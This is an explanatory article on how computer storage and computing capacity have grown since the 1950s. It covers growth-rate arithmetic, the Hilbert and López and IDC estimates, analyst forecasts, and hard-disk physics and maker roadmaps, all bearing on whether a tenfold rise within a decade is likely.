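# The growth of computer storage and computing capacity, and whether a tenfold increase within a decade is likely

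## What is measured, and the growth rate a tenfold increase requires

Computer storage is equipment that keeps digital data for later use, such as hard disks, magnetic tape, and the flash chips inside phones and laptops. Computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that processors can do in a given time. Both have grown enormously since the mid-twentieth century. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017), a paper by three IBM researchers, compares a 1960 chip that held between one and five bits of data with a 2017 flash chip, 12 millimetres square, that held 256 billion. On average, that is a tenfold gain roughly every five years.

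People who plan data centres extrapolate such growth, as do people who try to predict when machine intelligence will arrive, from the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 onward. Both groups need to know whether another tenfold increase within ten years is likely. The answer depends heavily on what one measures. The combined computing power of the world's AI chips has lately grown tenfold in two to three years. Hard disks, at their recent pace, would need more than twenty years to fit ten times as many bits into the same area.

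### Bits, bytes and prefixes

The basic unit of data is the bit, a choice between two possibilities, usually written 0 and 1. The American mathematician Claude Shannon first defined it in print in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), crediting the word to his colleague J. W. Tukey. He noted that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. Each additional relay doubles the number of possible states, so N relays have 2ᴺ states and store N bits. Capacity measured in bits therefore adds up, and two punched cards hold twice as much as one. A byte is eight bits, enough to represent one of 256 values, or one letter of English text in the common encodings.

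Larger amounts use metric prefixes. A gigabyte is 10⁹ bytes, a terabyte 10¹² (many laptops hold about one), a petabyte 10¹⁵, an exabyte 10¹⁸ and a zettabyte 10²¹. Programmers long used "kilobyte" for 1,024 bytes, because 1,024 is a power of two, and some software still does. NIST's *SP 330*, the official American guide to the metric system, rules this out. It defines a kilobit as 1,000 bits and gives "kibi" as the prefix for 1,024. The gap between the two conventions grows with each prefix, from 2.4% at kilo to 10% at tera and 18% at zetta, so confusing them when converting a world total can cause an error about as large as a year's growth. BIPM's *Resolution 3 of the 27th CGPM* (2022), a decision of the treaty conference on metric units, added ronna (10²⁷) and quetta (10³⁰), partly because data science would soon need names for numbers above 10²⁴.

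### Storage, working memory and speed

Storage keeps its contents when the power is off. Working memory, usually a type of chip called DRAM, holds what the processor is currently using and loses it without power. Computing speed is the number of operations per second, and the usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

A single machine has separate figures for storage, memory, processing speed and memory bandwidth. The DGX Spark, a desktop computer that NVIDIA sells for AI work, has 4 terabytes of storage, 128 gigabytes of working memory and a top speed of one petaFLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations, a second. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, is 273 gigabytes a second. Reading through its memory once therefore takes about half a second, during which the processor could in principle do about 470 trillion operations.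 A processor ten times as fast would barely speed up a task that already has to wait for data from memory.

Speed figures also depend on the precision of the numbers being processed. The Spark reaches its petaFLOP only on four-bit numbers, which can take just sixteen values. Processors generally perform fewer operations per second on longer numbers, so comparing an old chip with a new one can overstate the progress if the new chip's figure is for a shorter format.

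### Four quantities that share a name

A claim that storage has grown tenfold can refer to at least four things.

Areal density is the amount of data that fits on a unit of a device's surface, usually given in bits per square inch. It depends on physics and manufacturing. On a magnetic disk, for example, it depends on how narrow a track and how short a mark the drive can write. Shipments are the capacity that manufacturers sell in a year, which depends on density, the number of devices people buy, and the amount of recording surface in each one. The installed base is all the capacity in use at one time. The market research firm IDC (2020) defines it as the capacity deployed over several years minus the capacity of devices that have failed or left service. Capacity per dollar depends on competition and shortages as well as engineering.

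Shipments and installed base are easy to confuse because both are measured in exabytes. Suppliers added more than 700 exabytes in 2018, according to IDC figures in I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023*. The installed base two years later was 6.7 zettabytes (6,700 exabytes), nearly ten times as much.

People often use two other numbers in place of storage capacity, but neither measures it well. One is the amount of data the world creates. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* (2021) put that at 64.2 zettabytes for 2020, far more than all the storage in existence could have held, but less than 2% of it was kept into 2021. Most of the rest was either watched or used once, or overwritten with newer data. The other number is spending. In the second quarter of 2026, companies spent 33.7% more than a year earlier on the storage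 systems that IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) covers. Most of that increase came from higher prices. A gigabyte cost about $0.29 in the first quarter and $0.39 in the second, and IDC expects the capacity shipped in 2026 to fall.

The four proper measures can diverge even within one product. Fontana and colleagues tabulated data on the hard disk industry year by year, and their figures for 2012 and 2016 give three of the measures directly. Calculating the fourth, the installed base, requires an assumption about how long drives last. Here every drive is assumed to last exactly five years, so the base is the sum of the last five years' shipments.

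| Hard disks | 2012 | 2016 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areal density (gigabits per square inch) | 750 | 1,100 | 1.5 |
| Capacity shipped in the year (exabytes) | 380 | 693 | 1.8 |
| Installed base, with five-year lives (exabytes) | 1,370 | 2,657 | 1.9 |
| Capacity per dollar (gigabytes) | 10 | 26 | 2.6 |

The average drive sold in 2016 held about 2.5 times as much as the average drive sold in 2012, although density had risen by less than half. Much of the difference came from extra disks, or platters, in each drive. Fontana and colleagues describe makers going from four platters to seven or eight as drives went from 4 to 10 terabytes. The average price of a drive barely changed, from about $65 to $63, so capacity per dollar rose along with capacity per drive. Total capacity shipped grew more slowly because buyers bought fewer drives, 425 million in 2016 against 577 million in 2012.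 The installed base grew a little faster than shipments because it still reflected the rapid growth before 2012, as the small drives of 2008 and 2009 dropped out and much larger ones replaced them.

### The rate that gives a factor of ten

Suppose a quantity grows by the same fraction g every year. After one year it is (1 + g) times its starting size, after two years (1 + g)², and after ten years (1 + g)¹⁰. For a tenfold increase in a decade,

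(1 + g)¹⁰ = 10, so g = 10^(1/10) − 1 = 0.259.

A quantity must grow by an average of 25.9% a year to increase tenfold in ten years, because each year's growth builds on the last. Dividing the total rise of 900% by ten gives 90% a year, but growth at that rate would multiply the quantity by about 613 over the decade.

The same reasoning turns any growth rate into a tenfold time, the number of years T that the quantity needs to grow by a factor of ten. Setting (1 + g)ᵀ = 10 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

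T = ln 10 / ln(1 + g).

Many sources quote doubling times rather than growth rates. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, since 2 to the power 3.32 is 10. Achieving it in a decade therefore requires a doubling every 3.0 years, or growth of 25.9% a year. IDC reported in 2020 that the world's stored data was doubling about every four years, a rate at which a tenfold increase would take about thirteen years.

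| Growth per year | Factor after ten years | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 24.2 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 12.6 |
| 25% | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| 25.9% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| 41.4% | 32.0 | 6.6 |

The last row corresponds to a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for the number of components on a chip. The rows above it show how much a small error in the rate matters. Near the threshold, one percentage point changes the ten-year result by about 8%. A forecast of 20% to 30% annual growth therefore allows anything from about a sixfold to a fourteenfold increase over the decade.

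At the growth rates of 2012 to 2016, the formula gives 24 years for a tenfold increase in hard disk density, 15 for shipments, 14 for the installed base and just under 10 for capacity per dollar. Of these, only capacity per dollar was growing fast enough to increase tenfold in a decade. The data for the other measures were equally good, so whether disk storage was growing that fast in 2016 depended on the measure chosen.

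### The same threshold for prices

Storage prices usually appear as dollars per gigabyte or terabyte, which is capacity per dollar turned upside down. If capacity per dollar grows by a fraction α in a year, the price of a gigabyte ends the year at 1/(1 + α) of what it was. The yearly fall in price, β, is therefore

β = 1 − 1/(1 + α) = α/(1 + α).

If capacity per dollar grows 25.9% a year, the price of a unit of capacity falls 20.6% a year and reaches a tenth of its starting level after ten years. The gap between the two percentages widens at higher rates. For example, 100% growth in capacity per dollar is a price fall of only 50%. A price fall of 25.9% a year would produce a twentyfold gain in a decade.

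Fontana and colleagues use this formula more narrowly, with α as the annual growth of areal density and β as the annual price fall that should follow if a square inch of storage costs the same to make each year. Disk density grew 14% a year from 2008 to 2016, which under that assumption implies a price fall of about 12% a year. The actual fall was 21% a year. Density is therefore a poor guide to price, at least over eight years.

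Later figures from IBM are less favourable on every measure. In *Data Storage Trends*, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) report that from 2012 to 2025 disk density grew 8.5% a year and shipments 12%, while the price of a terabyte fell 13% a year, equivalent to a 15% annual rise in capacity per dollar. At these rates, tenfold increases would take about 28, 20 and 17 years respectively. Capacity per dollar, the only measure that had met the threshold up to 2016, therefore fell well short of it over the longer period. Lauhoff and Shahidi take density from the best product on sale each year, but they compute price as the industry's total revenue divided by all the bits it shipped. A new high-density drive can therefore raise the density figure at once but take years to affect the price figure.

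### Why the charts use a logarithmic scale

A quantity that grows tenfold per decade rises from 1 to 1,000 in thirty years. On a chart 10 centimetres high with a linear scale, the first decade's growth takes up less than a millimetre of height, so the line looks flat at first and then shoots upward. A reader could easily conclude that the growth rate increased near the end, although it was the same throughout.

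On a logarithmic scale, equal factors have equal height, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that grows by the same factor each year therefore appears as a straight line, and its slope depends on the size of that factor, as MathBench's *Log transform straightens out exponential growth* explains. The time needed for a tenfold increase is the horizontal distance over which the line rises by one power of ten. If growth slows, the line becomes less steep.

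Logarithmic charts are hard to read without practice. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed 2,000 US residents the same series of deaths, half on a logarithmic chart and half on a linear one, and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. Of those shown the linear chart, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one, yet both groups were about equally confident. The question concerned amounts in single weeks, which linear charts show best, and the researchers acknowledged that other questions might have favoured the logarithmic chart. Logarithmic charts are better suited to showing growth rates over decades, but readers of storage charts may underestimate a modest bend in the line. A drop in growth from 25.9% to 15% a year makes the line only a little less steep,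 but it cuts the gain over the next decade from tenfold to fourfold.

If a measure of storage or computing has followed a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the line shows its tenfold time, or how long it took to grow by a factor of ten. The line is only partial evidence of whether the measure can grow tenfold again in the next ten years, because the causes of past growth may not last.

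## The world's stored information since 1986

In 1986 most of the world's stored information was on video cassettes, vinyl records, audio tapes, photographs and paper. The best-known study of its growth since then is *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), which covers 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. Hilbert and López estimated that humanity could store about 295 exabytes (2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes) in 2007, and that this capacity had grown 23% a year. That is just below the 25.9% a year needed for a tenfold increase in a decade, and at that rate the increase takes 11.1 years.

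### How they counted

Hilbert and López estimated how many devices of each type existed, multiplied each number by the capacity of an average device, and added the results. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 360 of them for storage. These ranged from trade reports on hard disks to United Nations statistics on paper production. The storage total covers 12 families of analogue media, such as books and VHS cassettes, and 13 digital ones, such as hard disks, DVDs and memory cards.

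In a two-part follow-up, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, Hilbert and López (2012) explained the choices behind the total. They had no reliable statistics on how full the world's hard disks were, so they treated every device as full. The 295 exabytes are therefore an installed base that includes empty space. The total also includes duplicates, so a million copies of a novel count a million times. Hilbert and López left out working memory because its main purpose is to help a processor calculate.

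A cassette's capacity isn't measured in bytes, so adding it to that of hard disks requires a common unit. For analogue video, Hilbert and López calculated how many binary digits each frame would need from the resolution of a television screen. But the same number of digits can hold very different amounts of information. If two successive frames of a film are identical, the second adds no information, so a compression program can replace it with a short instruction to repeat the first. Shannon's theory sets a limit on how far such programs can shrink a given kind of content without losing information. Hilbert and López approximated this limit with the best programs available in 2007, at a quality that people cannot distinguish from the original. They called the result "optimally compressed" bytes.

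Hilbert and López illustrate the effect of compression with one megabyte of disk space used for video. In 1986 the video would have been uncompressed. The best program of 2007 could shrink it to a sixtieth of its size, so they count the 1986 megabyte as only 0.017 compressed megabytes. They count it as 0.33 with the typical programs of 1993, 0.45 with those of 2000, and a full megabyte with those of 2007. The same disk space could therefore hold sixty times as much information in 2007 as in 1986.

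Compressed bytes are a suitable unit for studying how much information people keep, but someone planning a data centre needs to know the hardware capacity, which can grow at a different rate. IT World Canada reported that the 276 compressed exabytes on digital devices in 2007 took up 363 exabytes of hardware. The gap was much larger in earlier years, when compression was worse. Hilbert and López made estimates for only four years (1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007) because statistics on what people stored, and with which programs, were scarce.

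### Growth from 1986 to 2007

The world's total storage rose from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 exabytes in 2007, or 25.5% a year, on the slightly revised 2012 figures. Hilbert and López's original 2011 paper gave growth rates of 23% a year for storage, 28% for two-way telecommunication and 58% for general-purpose computing. The storage rate appears to be growth per person, because the paper also reports that storage per person doubled about every 40 months, which is 23% a year. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, gives revised rates for all the totals.

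| Quantity | Growth per year, 2011 paper | Tenfold time (years) | Growth per year, revised | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 23% | 11.1 | 25.5% | 10.1 |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 9.3 | 27.9% | 9.4 |
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 5.0 | 61% | 4.8 |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 39.5 | 7.3% | 32.7 |

On the revised figures, storage took a few weeks more than a decade to grow tenfold, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Storage grew 29% a year from 1986 to 1993, 19% from 1993 to 2000 and 28% from 2000 to 2007, so growth was fast enough for a tenfold increase per decade in the first and third periods.

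Hilbert also split the growth into three causes. From 1986 to 2007, the number of storage devices rose 4.6% a year, the average hardware capacity of a device rose 8%, and better compression increased the amount of content that fit in a given capacity by 11%. Multiplied together, these give the total growth of about 25% a year. Without compression, storage would have grown only 13% a year and taken 19 years to increase tenfold. This comparison overstates the contribution of compression, though, because a video cassette counts as a very large device holding very badly compressed content. When DVDs and hard disks replaced cassettes after 2000, average hardware capacity appeared to fall by 7% a year while compression appeared to improve by 38%.

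Digital storage grew 57.6% a year between 1986 and 2007, or about tenfold every five years, and better hardware contributed most to that growth. But less than 1% of stored information was digital in 1986. Digital storage overtook analogue only in 2002, and by 2007 it held 94% of the total. Some of the early digital growth therefore came from replacing older media, which could happen only once.

From 2000, total capacity continued to grow 28% a year, with little of the growth coming from the number of devices. That number levelled off at 22 or 23 per person, counting every book, disc and cassette family in the inventory.

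Computing grew much faster than storage. In 2007, the world's general-purpose computers, including personal computers, servers, phones and games consoles, could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second. Hilbert and López, quoted in History of Information's *Hilbert & López Study "The World's Technological Capacity*, compared this with a single human brain, whose maximum they put at 10¹⁷ nerve impulses a second. The computers' figure is 64 times as high, although an instruction and a nerve impulse are not the same kind of event.

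Most of the world's computing capacity was in chips built for particular tasks, such as graphics processors and the controllers in household appliances. These chips held 59% of the total in 1986 and 97% in 2007. Total capacity, including general-purpose computers, grew from 7.3 × 10¹⁴ to about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions a second, or roughly 81% a year, which is a tenfold increase every 3.9 years. Graphics processors, from which today's AI chips developed, had provided most of the capacity since the late 1990s. Hilbert and López measured only hardware, so better algorithms would add to these rates. But much of the capacity sat idle. They estimated that people used general-purpose computers only 6% to 9% of the time.

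### Extending the series past 2007

Hilbert (2017), in *Information Quantity*, extended the storage series to 2014 and estimated a total of 4.6 zettabytes, with average growth of "some 30%" a year since 1986. That rate would be above the threshold and would increase storage tenfold in under nine years. Nearly all of the improvement in the average rate comes from the last seven years of the series, when the total would have had to grow 47% a year.

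There are good reasons to doubt the 2014 figure of 4.6 zettabytes. Hilbert based the update on a mix of estimates and checked it against IDC studies of the "digital universe", which counted data that people created and sent as well as data they stored. The figure is also hard to reconcile with hard disk sales. Fontana and colleagues' shipment figures imply a disk installed base of about 1.4 zettabytes in 2012 and 2.7 zettabytes in 2016, and disks held most of the world's digital data. If the 2014 figure were right, IDC's 6.7 zettabytes for 2020 would mean growth of only 6.5% a year between the two dates, when disk makers alone were shipping about 0.7 zettabytes a year.

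Comparing hardware with hardware is a better way to extend the series. Hilbert and López's figure of 363 exabytes of digital hardware in 2007 and IDC's figure of 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 imply growth of 25% a year, or a tenfold increase in 10.3 years. IDC's estimate for 2007 was lower, at 264 exabytes, which gives 28% a year and 9.3 years. Neither rate is exact, because the two sources used different counting methods and IDC's 2007 figure included working memory. Still, both are close to the rate for 1986 to 2007, so the world's storage grew about tenfold per decade for more than thirty years.

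IDC's more recent figures are lower. The title of the study behind IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* puts the installed base at 7.9 zettabytes in 2021, 18% more than a year earlier, and its cost at $370 billion, or just under five cents a gigabyte. Wasabi, a cloud storage company, cites an IDC forecast of about 19% annual growth through 2025, which would have brought the total to about 16 zettabytes. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes just over 13 years. In 2025 Adam Wright, who manages the research at IDC, said "uncertainty and restraint" marked the expansion of storage.

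### Data created and data kept

The numbers in most news stories about data are far larger. They usually come from IDC's DataSphere, which IDC (2025) defines as the data that the world creates, captures, replicates and consumes in a year. This is a yearly flow, whereas storage capacity is the amount of data that can be held at one time.

A streaming company may keep a few dozen copies of a film on its servers. If ten million people watch it, the network delivers ten million copies, and each phone or television discards its copy moments after showing it. These deliveries can all add to the DataSphere, but none of them requires permanent storage. Similarly, security cameras that record over last week's footage keep producing data without needing more storage.

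Hilbert and López found the same gap between storage capacity and communicated information before streaming became common. In 1986 all the world's storage, including paper, could have held less than 1% of the information communicated that year. By 2007 the share had risen to 16%. Television accounted for well over 90% of the communicated information because they counted a programme once for each set that received it.

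FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data* reports that IDC attributed the unusually large volume of data in 2020 to people working, studying and entertaining themselves at home during the pandemic. Only a small part of that data was kept into 2021. It comes to at most 1.3 zettabytes, close to the 1.2 zettabytes by which the installed base grew over roughly the same period.

IDC's latest figures, given by its chief executive in *Flying Blind* (Larini, 2026), put the data generated in 2025 at 6.9 petabytes a second, rising to 17.1 petabytes a second in 2029. These rates equal 218 and 539 zettabytes a year. If the installed base did reach 16 zettabytes in 2025, that year's data would have filled it from empty in about 27 days. Larini adds that only one-tenth of the data is original content, but even that tenth, about 22 zettabytes, would have exceeded the installed base.

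Data creation is forecast to grow 25.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, a rate that would increase it tenfold in almost exactly ten years. Storage may not keep pace. On IDC's figures, the DataSphere grew about 28% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the installed base of storage capacity grew roughly 19% a year, so the world could keep a shrinking share of its data.

Confusing data creation with storage capacity can cause large errors. A widely quoted IDC white paper forecast that the DataSphere would grow from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 zettabytes by 2025. This forecast of data creation turned out too low. Anyone who read it as a forecast of storage would have expected about eleven times the capacity that IDC's other forecast implied.

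Estimates that measure different things sometimes match by accident, which hides the difference. For 2007, IDC reported a digital universe of 281 exabytes, close to Hilbert and López's 295. Hilbert (2015), in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories*, points out that IDC's number included messages and other data in transit and counted uncompressed digits, while the 295 exabytes were storage capacity alone, in compressed bytes. The choice of definition also changes the growth rate. One American study in Hilbert's review found that the bytes people consumed outside work grew 5.4% a year from 1980 to 2008, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 44 years.

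### Forecasts of storage

John Monroe, an analyst at Furthur Market Research, tracks the storage that businesses buy. According to his figures from March 2026, it grew 29% a year from 2010 to 2020, fast enough for a tenfold increase in nine years. Growth then fell to 2.2% in 2022 and was 4% in 2023.

Those two low rates almost certainly describe growth in yearly shipments. Monroe (2024) estimated that the active installed base passed one zettabyte in 2016 and reached 5.7 zettabytes in 2023, an average growth of about 28% a year. If the base had grown only 2.2% and 4% in the last two years, it would have had to grow about 40% a year in the previous five, well above his figure for the decade. An installed base can keep growing quickly for some years while yearly shipments stay flat.

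In August 2022, *The Escalating Challenge of Preserving Enterprise Data* (Monroe, 2022) predicted that makers of business storage would fall far short of demand through 2030, even at maximum production. Yet growth slumped to nearly zero that year. The amount of data companies want to keep is evidently a poor guide to how much storage they will buy in a given year, since they can delete data, compress it or put off a purchase.

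Monroe still expected a recovery. In 2024 he forecast annual increases of at least 25% to 30% until 2030, followed by a lasting slowdown. He argues that growth above 25% cannot be sustained from 2031 to 2050 because of manufacturing limits, cost, energy rules and concern about sustainability. He also assumes that companies will use AI to store data more efficiently. In *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before* (2025), however, he expects generative AI to make all stored data seem indispensable and owners even more reluctant to delete anything.

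He classes about 70% of annual shipments as suitable for an "active archive" of data that people seldom use, and projects that this part will grow from 1.4 zettabytes in 2025 to 40 in 2050. That is an average of 14% a year, or tenfold every 17 years, but he predicts that growth will slow over the period. If shipments grew 25% to 30% a year until 2030, they would need to grow only 11% or 12% a year afterwards to reach his 2050 figure. On that path, they would grow about fivefold between 2026 and 2036.

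A 25-year forecast rests mostly on assumptions, and Monroe's own scenarios differ widely. In 2024 he projected that annual shipments would reach 22, 47 or 93 zettabytes by the end of the period. Even the highest figure implies average growth of only about 17% a year from 2025. The shortage of 2025 and 2026 has cast doubt on the fast growth he expected before 2030, though disk makers' plans will matter more than any analyst's forecast. Fujifilm, which distributes his 2022 paper, makes magnetic tape and would benefit if more data were archived. That is a reason for caution about his estimate of how much data belongs in archives, but it does not obviously explain a forecast of slower growth.

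Brad Johns, another storage analyst, forecast slower growth for the present decade, with the installed base rising from 7.8 zettabytes in 2020 to 22.8 in 2030, a factor of 2.9. At that rate, 11.3% a year, a tenfold increase would take more than 21 years.

Johns and Monroe must be measuring different things. If Monroe's active base grew steadily between his figures for 2016 and 2023, it was about 2.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a third of the 7.8 zettabytes Johns starts from. Monroe's base does not reach 7.8 zettabytes until about 2025. Johns's number is much closer to IDC's count of all storage, which was 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and 7.9 in 2021, so he probably includes consumer devices or older equipment that Monroe leaves out.

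If Johns uses a definition like IDC's, his forecast can be checked against IDC's path to 2025. The installed base would have to grow only about 7% a year from 16 zettabytes in 2025 to reach his 22.8 in 2030. That would be a severe slowdown from IDC's 19% a year, and Johns's forecast may well be too low. But even 19% a year for a whole decade would give only a 5.7-fold increase. A tenfold increase between 2025 and 2035 would bring the base to 160 zettabytes, not far below the roughly 200 that Monroe expects for his narrower measure in 2050.

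## Hard disks

Most of the world's digital data sits on hard disks. Lauhoff and Shahidi estimate that disk makers shipped about 1,645 exabytes of capacity in 2025, compared with roughly 1,000 for flash chips and under 200 for tape. Only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba still make hard disks, so growth in the world's storage depends heavily on how many bits they can fit on a disk and how many drives they choose to build.

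### How a disk stores a bit

A disk drive contains a stack of spinning platters with a thin magnetic film on each side. The film consists of metal grains a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and each grain acts as a magnet that points either up or down. A head on a moving arm floats just above the surface. To write a bit, the head applies a magnetic field that turns a small patch of grains the same way. A sensor in the head reads the bit by detecting the field above the patch. The patches lie end to end along circular tracks, so areal density is tracks per inch multiplied by bits per inch of track.

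Slides that Seagate presented at the Library of Congress in March 2026 give the size of a bit at successive densities.

| Density (per square inch) | Width × length of a bit (nanometres) | Area (square nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 803 × 80 | 64,240 |
| 100 gigabits | 227 × 28 | 6,356 |
| 1 terabit | 51 × 13 | 663 |
| 3 terabits | 21 × 10 | 210 |

The area of a bit shrinks about 305-fold from the top row to the bottom. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR, 2026) dates the start of this change to 1997. Most of the reduction came from narrower tracks, since the width of a bit fell 38-fold and its length only eightfold. A bit was once ten times as wide as it was long and is now about twice as wide, so narrowing the tracks until the bits were square would only double the density again.

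### Why small grains lose their data

Smaller bits need smaller grains, because the patch that stores a bit must cover several grains to be read reliably. Its edges follow the irregular grain boundaries, so the fewer grains it covers, the more ragged its edges are relative to its size, and the more often the sensor misreads it. If the grains sit about 7 nanometres apart, a bit of 21 by 10 nanometres covers only about four.

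But heat makes small grains unstable. The atoms in a grain constantly jostle, and now and then the jostling is strong enough to flip the grain's magnetisation. The average time before this happens is

τ = τ₀ exp(KV / k_B T),

where V is the grain's volume, K is the energy per unit of volume that it takes to flip the grain, T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and τ₀ is about a billionth of a second. Because the volume is in the exponent, a modest reduction in size has an enormous effect. When KV is 60 times k_B T, a grain keeps its direction for more than three billion years on average. A grain of the same material with half the volume keeps it for about three hours.

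Makers can compensate by using a material with a higher K, since a grain with half the volume and twice the K is just as stable. But such a grain takes a stronger field to write, and the head's field is limited because the iron alloy in its tip can only become so strongly magnetised. Disk engineers therefore have three conflicting requirements: small grains for a clean signal, a high K so that the grains keep their data, and a low K so that the head can write them.

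Heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR, resolves part of the conflict by briefly lowering the effective K. The film is an iron-platinum alloy, which is very stable at room temperature. As the head passes, a laser heats a tiny spot to the alloy's Curie point, the temperature at which it loses its magnetisation, so that a modest field can set the direction of magnetisation. The spot cools within about a nanosecond, and the grains become hard to flip again. A lens cannot focus the light to a spot this small because its wavelength is many times the width of a track. The head therefore contains a near-field transducer, a tiny metal antenna that concentrates the laser's energy. The platters must be glass because aluminium could deform in the heat.

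HAMR leaves other limits in place. According to Seagate, smaller grains lose some of their magnetic strength and stability, and their Curie points vary more, so a heat pulse that makes one grain writable may not do the same for its neighbour. The sensor also has to shrink, and a smaller sensor is more affected by random magnetic noise.

A tenfold gain in density would run into these limits. The best disk on sale in 2025 stored about 2,130 gigabits per square inch. At ten times that density, each bit would have an area of 30 square nanometres, less than one grain takes up at a spacing of 7 nanometres. Makers would need far smaller grains, or a way to store a bit in a single grain. Seagate's candidates include a film whose grains lie in a regular pattern, as a step towards "patterned" disks with a separate magnetic island for each bit, and a method of recording three or more magnetic levels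 instead of two. Neither has a cheap manufacturing process yet.

### Sixty years of prices

For most of the disk's history, engineers shrank bits quickly, and prices fell much faster than they do now. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) found that the price of storage fell by thirteen orders of magnitude between 1955 and 2015, which is a factor of ten every 4.6 years, or 39% a year. The average rate was the same over the last thirty years of the record, which cover only disks.

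Prices fell much more slowly at the end of the period than the average suggests. AI Impacts found that the cheapest disks cost about $30 a terabyte in 2015, barely less than in 2011. The industry average was about $15 in 2025. Prices therefore roughly halved in ten years, whereas the old trend would have cut them by a factor of about 150. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2015 figure is for the cheapest drive and the 2025 figure is an average, but no plausible correction would account for so large a difference.

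Lauhoff and Shahidi give rates for 2012 to 2025, after this slowdown, and their 2025 levels show whether progress has slowed further. They continue the IBM series that Fontana and colleagues published in 2017, so readers can join the two sets of figures at 2016.

| Hard disks | 2016 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2012–2025 | Tenfold time (years) | Growth per year, 2016–2025 | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
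| Areal density (gigabits per square inch) | 1,100 | 2,130 | 8.5% | 28 | 7.6% | 31 |
| Capacity shipped (exabytes) | 693 | 1,645 | 12% | 20 | 10% | 24 |
| Capacity per dollar (gigabytes) | 26 | 67 | 15% | 17 | 11% | 22 |

Growth was slower after 2016 on all three measures. Part of the difference may be due to floods in Thailand, which closed disk factories in late 2011 and pushed up prices. A price series that begins in 2012 therefore starts unusually high, which makes the later fall look steeper.

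Lauhoff and Shahidi compiled their figures from public sources and combined all types of hard disk, regardless of capacity, width or number of platters. This particularly affects the price series, because small laptop drives cost more per terabyte than large data-centre drives. As laptops switched to flash, the small drives dropped out of the average, so the average price per terabyte would have fallen even if no model had become cheaper. That shift is now mostly complete, so it can do little to lower the average over the next decade.

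The density figure is uncertain. Another of Lauhoff and Shahidi's slides puts disk density growth at about 11% a year, without giving the period. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 22 years instead of 28. DSHR also gives about 11% and dates the slowdown to around 2010, but thinks HAMR could speed up growth significantly.

### Roadmaps to 100 terabytes

The largest drive on sale in 2026 holds 44 terabytes. A tenfold increase by 2036 would mean a 440-terabyte drive, and none of the three makers has announced anything close to that. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* (2026) sets out their plans.

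| Maker | Largest drive in 2026 | Next steps | Furthest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 44 TB | 50 TB in 2028, 60 TB by 2029–2030 | over 80 TB in 2031, then about 100 TB |
| Western Digital | 40 TB | 60 TB in 2028 or 2029 | about 100 TB in 2029–2030, over 140 TB later in the 2030s |
| Toshiba | 34 TB (samples) | about 40 TB around 2027 | larger HAMR drives late this decade |

These are maximum capacities, and the largest drives generally use shingled recording, in which each track partly covers the one before it. Shingling fits more tracks on a platter, but changing old data means rewriting the tracks that overlap it. Customers often have to alter their software to use these drives.

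The companies are increasing drive capacity in different ways. Seagate has committed to HAMR and keeps ten platters in each drive. Western Digital is extending ePMR, an older method that steadies writing with an electric current in the head, and plans to go from 11 platters to as many as 14. Toshiba uses a microwave-assisted head and up to 12 platters, and will be the last to adopt HAMR in volume.

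Seagate's path from 44 terabytes in 2026 to 80 in 2031 works out to about 13% growth a year. Western Digital projected much faster growth at its Innovation Day in February 2026, with 100-terabyte HAMR drives by 2029, according to StorageReview's *WD Maps Out 100TB+ HDD Roadmap and Performance Breakthroughs for AI Storage* (2026). Going from 40 to 100 terabytes in three years requires 36% growth a year. Extra platters would supply some of that, but each platter would still have to hold almost twice as much as it does now.

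Western Digital's more recent statements make the 2029 date look optimistic. According to *西部数据电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report with an AI-assisted translation of the company's October call with investors, two large cloud companies should finish testing the first HAMR drives in early 2027, with volume shipments starting by the middle of that year. Tests of a second generation, with 11 platters of 5 terabytes each, should begin in the second half. A 55-terabyte drive would therefore still be in testing in late 2027, leaving about two years to nearly double its capacity. The head of Hoya, which makes the glass for disk platters, has also described its expected orders, and Tom's Hardware infers from them that Western Digital will not use glass platters in high volume for at least a couple of years.

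HAMR's history is a reason to expect delays. From about 2016, Seagate repeatedly said that high-volume production would begin the following year. It aimed to ship 20-terabyte HAMR drives in volume around 2020, but the near-field transducers were unreliable, the iron-platinum film wore out under repeated heating, and too many units failed in manufacturing. Tom's Hardware dates high-volume production to 2024. DSHR dates volume shipments to 2025, 14 years after the laboratory demonstration, and warns that reaching 100 terabytes "may take longer than they project". Earlier disk forecasts were also too optimistic.

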